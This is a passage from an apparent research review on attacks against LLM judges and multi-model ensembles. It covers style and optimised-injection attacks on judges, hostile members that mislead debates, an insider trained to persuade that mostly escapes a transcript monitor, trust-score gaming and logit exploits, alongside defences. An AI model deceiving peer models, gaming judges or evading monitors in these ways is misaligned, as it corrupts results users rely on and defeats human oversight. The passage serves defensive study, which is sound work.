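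Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. A second version gives more weight to confident mistakes:

weighted rate = (total confidence on wrong picks) ÷ (total confidence on all picks).

Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on those and 0.6 on the other 80. Its error rate is 20%, but weighted by confidence it is 18 ÷ (18 + 48), or 27%. The difference matters if a system passes the judge's confidence on to a later vote.

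Even the small models wrote false arguments that won, often with high confidence from the judge. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when the answers had 90 to 120 words. Most also did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to trick a model. But a judge that shares a misconception will pick it however it is worded, and no model argued neutrally for the wrong answer, so the study cannot show whether the judge was persuaded or just didn't know the right answer.

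### Style

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BITE, which changes how an answer is written but keeps its meaning. It uses eight kinds of edit, such as making the text longer or changing its tone. The attacker needs only the judge's score for each version.

BITE starts with one answer and runs for 25 rounds. In each round, it takes one of the best versions so far, chooses an edit, has a helper model rewrite the text, and submits the result to the judge. The change in score updates an estimate of how well that edit works on similar answers. BITE always chooses the edit with the highest value of

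predicted gain + α × uncertainty about the gain,

so a larger α leads it to try unfamiliar edits more often.

On chatbot benchmarks, this raised scores by 1.35 to 2.01 points on average, depending on the judge, on a scale of 1 to 9. More than 65% of the edited answers scored higher than the originals. The attack also worked on factual questions. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had the same judges review research papers:

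| Judge | Original score | Repeated general rewriting | Random style edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

For the two judges whose scores rose most, random edits produced more than four fifths of the increase. The attacker therefore gains more from repeated access to the scores than from choosing edits cleverly. Some of the increase may be luck, since keeping the best of many versions favours those that scored high by chance.

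A member of an ensemble normally submits one answer and never receives its score, so it cannot run BITE on the ensemble's own judge. It could practise on a public copy of that judge. Practising on a different model would help less, because edits that raised the score from one judge often failed with another. All five judges gave higher scores to longer text and italics, but Gemini and Qwen also scored special characters higher, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored them lower.

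Yang and colleagues started with good answers from GPT-4.1-mini on the chatbot benchmarks. Their results therefore show that style can raise a judge's opinion of a good answer, but not how often it can make a judge rank a wrong answer above a right one.

### Optimised and injected text

Other attacks search for text that sways the judge regardless of what the answer says. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, JudgeDeceiver. The attacker knows the question and the judge's instructions, but not the competing answers or how many there are. A hostile model in the group would be in a similar position.

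JudgeDeceiver has a public model write stand-ins for the competing answers. It then searches for a short sequence of tokens to add to the attacker's answer. The main quantity it minimises is

loss = −log P(the judge writes that the attacker's answer is best).

Two further terms focus the search on the word that names the chosen answer and keep the added text from looking unusual. The search also swaps the order of the answers so that the attack works wherever the targeted answer appears. The attack needs the weights of the judge or of a substitute model. Shi and colleagues report high success rates on two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B.

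Later tests suggest that such sequences work poorly on other models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks. Attacks that used a model's weights to search for effective text transferred badly between judges. The strongest attack combined several fixed templates of injected text and needed no search. But these searches were limited, and Tamber and colleagues found that a small search can make a model look more robust than it is. Their attacks ran for up to 512 steps and tested 256 versions at each step.

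Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely changed the score of a flawed answer. When the researchers optimised the answer and added irrelevant padding, its overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the padding grew longer. This single example shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference answer and then write "Yes" or "No". The verdict depends on the difference between the raw scores that the model gives these two words:

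F = score of "No" − score of "Yes".

The judge accepts the answer if F is negative. AdvJudge-Zero searches text to which the judge assigns high next-token probabilities, and keeps strings of up to seven tokens that make F negative. Because these strings are probable, a filter for improbable text would have little to detect.

When a string replaced the whole answer, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The attack counted as successful on a question if any string in a large set worked, and one set had 936 strings. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%.

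A hostile member would more plausibly add a string to a complete but wrong solution. In a test of this attack, false acceptance rates averaged 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. They were at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for two other specialised judges. All of these judges had the right answer in their instructions, which a judge in an ensemble usually does not.

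A member model can also learn to produce such text without an attacker. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model using verdicts from Qwen3-30B as the reward. In 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics and 3 of 10 on school mathematics, training collapsed and the model produced outputs that Qwen3-30B wrongly accepted. An ensemble could have the same problem if its judge, or a similar model, helped train one of its members.

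### Absolute scores and comparisons

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that judges were much easier to attack when they gave absolute scores than when they compared answers. The researchers searched for a short phrase that raised one model's scores, then added it to texts that other models scored. The phrase could raise a text's score to the maximum whatever the text said.

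Newer results partly support this finding. In the translation tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge gave absolute scores and 51.1% when it compared pairs of answers. But the two rates measure different things. An attack on an absolute score succeeds if the score rises by more than any real improvement in the answer would justify, while an attack on a pair succeeds only if the poor answer beats a good one. With GPT-5 as the judge, attacks on absolute scores succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the average rise was only about 1.2 points out of 10.

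In the pairwise test, the judges read every pair in both orders, so picking at random would fail 50% of the time. The strongest attack therefore left the judges no better than chance at telling a deliberately poor translation from a good one. Persuasion and style edits also worked in pairwise tests. Comparing answers makes it harder for an attacker to win but is not a sufficient defence.

Pairwise judging failed much more often on summaries than on questions. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, it failed on 74.0% of code summaries and 69.6% of text summaries, but on 28% to 31% of questions about logic, mathematics and general knowledge. An ensemble that answers factual questions is therefore probably safer from these attacks than one that writes summaries.

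The attacks' success also depended on the judge's instructions. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed 37.5% of the time with simple instructions and 96.3% of the time with more detailed ones. Li, Xu and colleagues then adjusted the instructions step by step to resist that attack, which cut the failure rate to 14.2%.

### More candidates and more attackers

Most ensembles have more than two members. Li, Xu and colleagues increased the number of candidate summaries from two to ten, with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge. The attacked answer won less often with more candidates, and the largest drop was between two and three. Chance explains part of this drop, because a judge that picks at random chooses a given answer half the time with two candidates and a third of the time with three.

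In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several candidates attack. A model ranked ten artificial résumés for the same job. Each attacker added one sentence that either praised the candidate or instructed the model to prefer that candidate, without introducing new qualifications. In some tests, all ten résumés listed five years of experience. In others, half listed ten years and half listed five. The table shows the average number of places a single attacker gained.

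| Attacker | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the attack and that weaker candidates only occasionally overtake stronger ones, but their figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 with an instruction suggest a worse problem. At worst, the five weaker candidates hold places six to ten without an attack, an average of eighth. A gain of 6.5 places from there puts the attacker between first and second on average, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates.

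The gains shrank as more candidates attacked. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, almost no attacker gained anything once about 80% of the résumés contained the added text. The attack therefore works best for a lone attacker, which is the case that matters most in an ensemble with one hostile member.

The result does not show that a system becomes safe when most members attack, because Baxi and colleagues measured how much each attacker gained, not how often any attacker won. Job applicants compete for the same place, so one attacker's gain is another's loss. But hostile members that all support the same wrong answer succeed if any one of them finishes first.

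### Panels of judges

A system can have several judges rate each answer and then combine their verdicts. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* tested this approach against an attack that repeatedly mutated and paraphrased text. The attack misled Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable open model, up to 73.8% of the time. A majority vote of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%.

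The benefit depends on choosing judges with different weaknesses. If all seven judges were as vulnerable as Gemma and failed independently, the attack would mislead a majority about 92% of the time. The panel's rate of 19.3% is what seven independent judges would produce if each failed on about 35% of attacks. The panel did better because its other members resisted attacks that misled Gemma, but the comparison does not show that it was safer than its most resistant member alone. Attacks also transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time, so a panel of similar open models may offer much less protection.

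These studies attacked judges on benchmark answers, outside any ensemble. Jo tested a complete ensemble, DecentLLMs, described earlier, which combines several judges' scores with a geometric median. It answered 71% of 100 hard multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64% and 50% for two methods in which members vote on a single leader's answer. Jo did not run those two methods. The figures for them assume that the leader's answer ranks about a third or halfway down the list, so they are little help in comparing DecentLLMs with a plurality vote.

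Jo then added hostile judges to a panel of eight honest ones for one example question. The hostile judges gave full marks to a hostile member's answer and zero to all honest answers. The system still chose a right answer with six hostile judges but chose the hostile answer with seven. Although seven is a minority of fifteen, a minority can pull a median towards either end of the honest scores.

The honest judges were also imprecise. With one hostile judge on the panel, the winning answer was right and had a combined score of 88.2 out of 100. A wrong answer from an honest member scored 83.0, higher than two of the right answers. A hostile answer of similar quality could have won even without hostile judges if its wording had raised most of the honest judges' scores by slightly more than five points. Jo's hostile member did not use such wording. Its answers contained advertisements and altered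 numbers, and most of the honest judges gave them low scores.

### Cleaning the text and retraining the judge

Style control estimates how much of a score comes from surface features, such as length and headings, and subtracts that amount. Yang and colleagues found that style control barely changed BITE's scores, and that a more flexible version did no better. BITE can exploit preferences that these features do not capture.

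Another defence separates the judge's instructions from the candidate's text, so that the judge does not follow commands hidden in an answer. Li, Xu and colleagues compared this with other defences on translations. In the table, "ordinary judging preserved" means the share of honest answers let through if the defence is a detector. For the other defences, it means how closely the scores of honest answers match their usual values.

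| Defence | Attack success that remained | Reduction, in points | Ordinary judging preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around the candidate's text | 61.1% | −1.4 | 93% |
| Structured separation, with reserved markers removed | 59.8% | 6.5 | 84% |
| Splitting words into different tokens | 16.8% | 42.9 | 30% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 32.0 | 43% |
| Language model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 32.4 | 67% |

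Separation did little to stop the attacks, although Li, Xu and colleagues tested it without retraining the judge to respect the boundary. It cannot help against persuasion or style, because both are part of the answer the judge has to read. The defences that stopped more attacks also disrupted the judging of honest answers. Even the language model used as a detector rejected a third of honest answers, and in an ensemble each such rejection removes an honest vote. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, so an attacker who knew might do better.

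Removing suspicious text protects only some judges. Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string that contained role markers, verdict words or similar features. The attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. Replacing the whole answer with one everyday word made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

For such a judge, the better option is retraining. Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective whenever an altered text scores higher than the original:

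penalty = w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. They found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others, while combining several kinds gives stronger protection and can also improve ordinary scoring. Li, Wu and Liu had a similar result. Retraining Omni-Judge on a balanced mix of nine types of string cut the success rate to 10.0%, while the same training on an unbalanced sample left it at about 32%. When they searched for new strings against the retrained judge, they found 3,954, which succeeded 12.3% of the time.

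## Experiments in which one member changes the others' votes through debate

Under a plurality vote, a hostile member can add only one vote to its own answer, but this limits its influence only if the members vote before reading one another's outputs. In a debate, the members first answer independently, then spend several rounds reading each other's answers and arguments and revising their own before they vote, so a hostile member may also change the others' votes.

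In the planet example, Jupiter wins by two to one if the members vote immediately. If C first persuades B to switch, Saturn wins by the same margin. In a group of seven where the six honest members all start with the right answer, the dishonest member has to persuade three of them to win the vote. One argument may be enough, because all six read it.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, an early test, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) instructed one of three models to defend a wrong answer for three rounds. This lowered the accuracy of the final vote by between 10% and almost 40%. Part of this loss came from replacing an honest vote with a hostile one. The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds isolates the effect of the debate. Groups of GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 percentage points, while groups of GPT-4o changed by less than 10 points in either direction. In *When collaboration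 fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reported a similar overall loss of 10% to 40% and found that neither adding members nor adding rounds reliably reduced it.

### The same model, honest or hostile

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how a hostile model affects a debate when it was added for its different strengths. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B first debated 262 hard mathematics problems for five rounds, and the honest members' final accuracy was 42%. Replacing one copy with gpt-oss-120b, a different open model, raised it to 71%. When the researchers instructed gpt-oss-120b to defend a plausible wrong answer, the honest members' accuracy fell to 22%.

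The honest Llama models changed their answers about equally often whether the newcomer was honest or hostile, 42% to 44% of the time in the first round of revision. Of those changes, 35% ended in a wrong answer with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one, so the models were open to both correction and deception.

Nilayam and colleagues also calculate how high the probability that a newcomer is hostile must be before adding it does more harm than good. Using the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, they get a break-even probability of about 98%. But this share was already 89% with three honest Llama models, so a hostile newcomer could hardly raise it. In terms of final accuracy, an honest newcomer adds 29 points and a hostile one removes 20, so the break-even probability is only 29 ÷ 49, or about 59%.

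A different model may also help when one member is already hostile. With one hostile and two honest Llama models, at least one honest member abandoned a right answer on 30.8% of the problems that both had initially solved. Replacing one of the honest Llama models with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6.1%. However, gpt-oss-120b is itself one of the two honest members measured, so some of the improvement may only mean that it is harder to sway than the model it replaced.

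### An insider trained to persuade

The hostile members in these experiments were ordinary models given hostile instructions. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model specifically to mislead a group. This insider, based on Qwen3-4B, debated with three honest copies of the larger Qwen3.5-9B on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each debate lasted three rounds, after which the honest members submitted their final answers. The researchers repeated the whole test three times.

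For each question, the insider had a randomly chosen wrong answer to promote. Ju and colleagues took the majority vote of the three honest members alone, so the insider could affect the result only by changing their votes.

With the new insider, the honest members' average accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues reproduced, a model trained to talk a single listener out of correct beliefs, reduced it to 42.8%. The other earlier attacks left it between 53.5% and 60.1%. The majority answer's accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 69.1% to 25.6% with the new insider and to 46.3% with the strongest earlier attack.

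The insider learned from transcripts of past debates to predict how the honest members would react to an argument. It then practised in simulated debates based on those predictions, and in real debates it used them to choose between drafts. From the second round on, it predicted a member's next answer correctly 82.7% of the time. This is close to the limit, since the honest model repeated its own answer only 84.7% of the time when rerun on the same text. About 3,000 transcripts were enough for this part of the training, but the insider also needed a similar number of live debates to refine its arguments.

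Ju and colleagues report that the insider learned to write derivations that appeared to lead to its answer, state the answer with great confidence, and claim that the group had already agreed on it. In one debate about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it argued for 12, and an honest member that had correctly answered 10 switched to 12.

That example also shows how easy these members were to mislead. They were small models, and their instructions limited each argument to three sentences with no other text, which left little room to check a calculation. The researchers had also told one of the three to be extremely suggestible. This member alone cannot account for the whole collapse, because even if it had been wrong every time under attack, the other two would have averaged only 38% accuracy, down from at least 53% without the attack. But it made a majority easier to win, because the insider then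 had to persuade only one of the other two.

The attack also worked on questions unlike those in its training. On four other tests, covering common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine, accuracy fell by 38 to 53 points. The honest members were still copies of Qwen3.5-9B, so these tests are weak evidence about other models. Ju and colleagues tried the insider against six other models in a separate game, in which the members try to agree on a number. It was the most effective attacker against four of them. When the honest members were copies of Gemma-3-12B, the group still agreed 75% of the time, compared with 94% without an attack, and the insider's training gave it no advantage.

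A transcript check offered little protection. Another copy of Qwen3.5-9B read each finished debate and had to name the hostile member, if there was one. It identified the trained insider in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack. In debates without an attacker, it accused an honest member 20.5% of the time.

### Filters and adversarial training

Ju and colleagues tested three existing defences that hide some messages from the honest members. They also tested adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist an attack by training it on examples of that attack.

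| Defence | What it does | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shows every message | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT, adapted | Hides members with lower confidence than the reader | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) | Hides up to one answer that the reader scores below its own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | Hides the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
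| Adversarial training | Trains the honest members on past attacks | 71.3% | 68.8% |

SAC had prevented a collapse when the attacker sent irrelevant answers, but it recovered only about 11 of the 43 points lost when the attacker sent persuasive text about the right question.

W-MSR was the best of the three filters, perhaps because it counts supporters instead of judging arguments. It is weaker once an honest member switches to the insider's answer, because two members then defend that answer and the filter hides only one of them from each remaining honest member.

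Adversarial training removed most of the effect. The researchers ran an earlier version of the insider against the honest members and collected the text that each member had read. The honest model then wrote several new replies to the same text. A reply counted as good if its answer matched the one that the same member had given at that point in a debate without an attacker, and as bad otherwise. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the good reply in each of 5,652 pairs. The method never used the correct answers to the questions, so it taught the members to answer as they would have without the insider.

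The trained members also resisted the strongest earlier attack, which they had not seen in training, and scored 68.1% against it. Their accuracy without an attack did not fall. Most of the work is in preparation, which requires a capable attacker to train against, thousands of debates with and without it, and permission to retrain the members. Designers often can't get that permission when other companies supply the models.

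Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the hardened members, so an attacker that adapts to the defence might do better. The training could also make members reject a correct answer from a lone dissenter, and such cases may be too rare to show in the overall accuracy.

### A model of stubbornness and influence

Sociologists have long studied how people in a group revise their opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied one of their standard models, published by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in 1990, to groups of language models. It treats each member's belief as a set of probabilities for the possible answers. After every round, the new belief is a mixture of three things:

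new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of the group's beliefs.

Here γ is the member's stubbornness, meaning its attachment to the answer it gave before the debate, and α is its resistance to changing its current belief. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weights in the average measure how much attention the member gives each participant, and they sum to one.

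Suppose A and B each start with 70% on Jupiter, while C puts 100% on Saturn and never moves. A and B have γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and they give all three members equal weight. The group's average belief in Jupiter is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.47, so after one round A and B each believe in Jupiter with probability

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.61.

The next three rounds bring this to 54%, 50.3% and 47.5%. A vote therefore still picks Jupiter after three rounds but unanimously picks Saturn after four. If the debate continued indefinitely, A and B would settle at 42%.

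Abedini and colleagues derive a condition for takeover, which they define as the hostile member determining more than half of the group's final average belief. It depends on the overall pull that the group exerts on an honest member,

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − (1 − γ)α).

In a group of N members who all read one another, a hostile member that never changes its mind takes over if the weight w that honest members give it satisfies

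w > [(N − 2) ÷ N] × [(1 − ψ) ÷ ψ].

In the example, ψ is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.17. C has a weight of 0.33, about twice what it needs.

A hostile member can take over in this sense without winning the vote, because the average includes its own belief. If A and B had started at 90%, they would have settled at 54% and still voted for Jupiter, even though C would have met the condition. Confident honest members are therefore harder to outvote than the formula suggests, and uncertain ones are easier.

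The model also helps explain why adding members protects some groups and not others. If five honest members instead of two start at 70% and give everyone equal weight, they settle at 52.5% and Jupiter wins. But if γ is zero, meaning members have no lasting attachment to their first answer, every honest member eventually adopts C's belief, and adding members only delays this. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, increasing the group from four to eight members generally made the attack less successful, whereas Kraidia and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding members.

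### How well the model fits real debates

Abedini and colleagues tested the equation on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The questions covered common sense and the choice of software tools, and each member reported a probability for every option over ten rounds. When the researchers fitted γ, α and the weights to a whole debate, the equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted it only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

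This is a close fit for such a simple equation, but beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so the last rounds are the easiest to predict. The fit also relies on having observed most of the debate. Before a debate starts, a designer would have to estimate the members' stubbornness from earlier debates. The equation has no term for whether an argument is correct, so it cannot predict when honest members will recognize a bad one.

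The results fit the predictions about the hostile member's position well. The researchers measured attack success as the share of honest members' answers that changed from right to wrong, on questions the group got entirely right without an attacker. The rate was 33% when all members read one another. It rose to 65% when the hostile member was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the others could communicate only through it, and fell to 24% when it was at the edge. Many systems use a central model to coordinate the rest, so the member in that position needs the most protection.

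A member can have this kind of influence without being hostile. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models debated diagnoses of plants from photographs. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict.

Making the honest members more stubborn reduces the hostile member's influence, and instructing them to be stubborn generally lowered attack success. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, remained highly vulnerable regardless of its instructions. Stubborn members also have more trouble reaching agreement and are harder to correct when they start out wrong.

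### Trust scores

The other option is to reduce w, the weight that honest members give to the hostile one. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner assign each member a trust score based on questions with known answers. The score appeared beside the member's messages, and the honest members were told to follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if a majority favored another.

In the simplest version, the members first answered ten warm-up questions, and each member's score was the square of its accuracy. A member that got 80% right received 0.64. The scores then stayed fixed. This worked well against an attacker that always gave wrong answers, but an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly kept its high score. A second version added checks on a randomly chosen 20% of later questions and updated the scores after each check. The table shows attack success rates,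 averaged over the three network positions and both sets of questions.

| Honest members | No trust scores | Fixed scores, attacker always wrong | Fixed scores, attacker honest in the warm-up | Updated scores, attacker honest in the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
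| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Once the attacker had manipulated the warm-up, fixed trust scores were worse than no scores, because the honest members had instructions to trust the attacker. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most resistant model without scores, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 95%. Updating the scores undid much of this harm, but for three of the five models the attacker still succeeded more often than without trust scores.

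The attacker in this test knew when the warm-up took place, which Abedini and colleagues describe as a worst case, but it did not choose when to attack after that. They acknowledge that an attacker would be harder to stop if it targeted only particular decisions of a kind that the known questions do not cover.

### Voting before discussion

The defences so far try to make the debate safer, but a designer can also take the vote before the debate starts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) gives a further reason to record the first answers. In its experiment, which had no hostile member, seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then over three rounds in which they read one another's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning.

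On the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, the models all agreed on 39.5% before the debate, 95.2% after one round, and 99.3% by the third. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

The debate barely reduced the number of errors, but it removed the disagreement that could have revealed them. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model disagreed in 16 of those cases. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. A system that flags answers for checking when the models disagree would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none after it.

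Shu ran further tests to find out why the models converged. On a slightly smaller set of 280 pieces of code, full debate raised unanimity from 43.2% to about 94%. Asking each model to look again, without showing it any other verdict, raised it to 83.6%, about 80% of the full increase. Showing the real verdicts without any reasoning raised it to about 90%, so the arguments themselves added only about four points.

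The other verdicts did influence which way the models moved. In the real debate, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority the model had seen. When Shu replaced the verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of the changes still followed the displayed majority. In a small group, this could let a hostile member sway a correct model without a good argument. For example, if A correctly answers Jupiter and B mistakenly answers Saturn, a hostile C only has to answer Saturn for A to see a majority against it.

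Shu had to exclude about half of the 600 pieces of code because at least one model's reply was unreadable. The models had disagreed more often on the excluded pieces, so disagreement may fall by a different amount on harder cases. A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

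Shu recommends checking answers against outside evidence before the models reconsider them or read one another's verdicts. To test this, he replaced one model's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its test cases. Across 2,037 such replacements, the new vote changed the majority eight times before the debate, correcting an error each time. It never changed the majority after the debate, because the majorities were then too large for one vote to overturn. The eight corrections involved only two pieces of code, so the direct benefit was small.

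Voting first lowers accuracy when the debate would have corrected honest errors. Shu's panel gained less than one percentage point from debating, so it would have lost little by voting first. Nilayam and colleagues' Llama models gained much more from debating with an honest gpt-oss-120b. A system can keep some of that gain by storing the first votes and checking any question on which the debate overturns the original majority. In the planet example, a later majority for Saturn would trigger a check, whether C had persuaded the others honestly or not.

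## Experiments that compare ways of combining under the same attack

Most of the attacks described so far each target a single way of combining models, so the results cannot show which way is safest. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) put the same kinds of hostile model into eight systems and tested those systems on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

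### One hostile model in eight systems

Each system started with five honest members, all versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on different data. The researchers then added a hostile member, which they made from the same base model in four ways. With prompting, they told it to be deceitful and sometimes answer wrongly. With steering, they added a fixed set of numbers to its internal values as it wrote. With fine-tuning, they trained it on wrong or unsafe answers. With reinforcement learning, they reversed the reward so that worse answers scored higher.

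Two of the systems were routers, one a language model and the other a graph neural network, which choose one member to answer each question. Two more had the members exchange text, by debating or by commenting on each other's answers. Another averaged the members' next-token scores, and a contrastive variant amplified the best member's scores. The last two, greedy soup and DARE-TIES, merged the models' parameters into one model.

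The table gives the average score over the ten datasets, out of 100.

| Way of combining | Honest members only | Prompted member added | Steered member added | Fine-tuned member added | Reinforcement-learning member added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 60.7 | 60.8 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Graph router | 54.5 | 52.7 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Debate | 57.8 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
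| Feedback | 46.3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Averaged token scores | 48.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Contrastive token scores | 43.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Greedy soup | 54.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 61.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 59.7 | 58.2 |

Yang, Ding and colleagues report worst average drops of 21.7% for the language-model router, 35.0% for the graph router, 4.8% for debate and 7.1% for feedback. They report no average loss for averaged token scores. The simple averages in the table give slightly different drops of 19% for the language-model router, 33% for the graph router and 6% for debate.

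This contrast overstates the advantage of averaging, because the routers' largest losses came from the steered model, which the researchers did not test with averaging. With the two kinds of hostile model they tested in all eight systems, the routers lost 9% to 14% and averaging gained about 3%.

A router is vulnerable because the model it chooses alone determines the answer. The steered model barely worked, and on its own it got every question wrong on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding it cut the graph router's accuracy there from 73.8% to 26.0%. If the router otherwise did as well as before, it must have sent about two thirds of the questions to the steered model. The attack succeeded because the router chose badly, so the hostile text did not need to be persuasive.

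The same model did little harm in a debate, where accuracy on GSM8K went from 65.3% to 65.9%. The other members can easily ignore nonsense. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained to persuade did far more damage, so the small losses for debate in this comparison are weak evidence of how it would fare against a skilled attacker.

Greedy soup adds a model to the merge only if doing so improves the score on development questions. This rule kept the hostile model's influence small. DARE-TIES lost only three points on average with the reinforcement-learning model, but its accuracy on graph problems fell from 51.8% to 14.5%. Neither result proves that merging is safe, because *RogueMerge* (2026) shows that models built to survive merging can still steer the merged model.

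Yang, Ding and colleagues did not test a sixth honest member, so the table mixes the effect of hostility with the effect of adding a model. The extra model may explain why the feedback system improved by five points with a hostile member. In another test with five different models, adding a hostile one raised accuracy on GSM8K in three of eight cases, once from 56.9% to 79.1%.

### Why averaging held up

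Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the result for averaging to the small, fixed coefficient that each model's scores receive, which limits how far one model can move the total. The contrastive variant offers a test of this explanation. It ranks the members on development questions and computes

new score = best member's score + 0.2 × (best member's score − worst member's score).

The contrastive system gives the best member a coefficient of 1.2, the worst −0.2, and the others 0. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 37.1% with the fine-tuned model and to 22.0% with the reinforcement-learning model. The accuracy of plain averaging rose from 59.6% to 68.4% with the first model and to 61.3% with the second.

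This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Yang, Ding and colleagues do not say how the hostile models ranked. The reinforcement-learning model alone scored 34.8% on GSM8K, slightly above the unmodified base model, so its training had not made it worse at these questions. The contrastive system scored lower than this supposedly hostile model did alone, which suggests that subtracting one model's scores from another's also damaged the text. The weight used for plain averaging is also unclear, because the stated one third per model fits three models but not six.

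A more important limitation is that the researchers trained these models to give wrong answers, not to exploit the averaging rule. A model designed to exploit the rule could produce extreme token scores, and the result does not prove that averaging would resist such a model.

### Attacks aimed at the average

The effect of extreme scores depends on whether the system averages raw scores or probabilities. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and then converts these scores into probabilities. Logits have no upper limit. *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (2024) notes that one part of a combined model could have more influence than its weight is meant to allow if it produces larger logits, and describes converting the logits to probabilities as one remedy.

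Suppose five honest members each score "Jupiter" two points above "Saturn", giving probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the system averages logits, a hostile sixth member can make "Saturn" the combined answer by scoring it more than ten points above "Jupiter". If the system averages probabilities, "Jupiter" keeps at least 73% whatever the sixth member reports.

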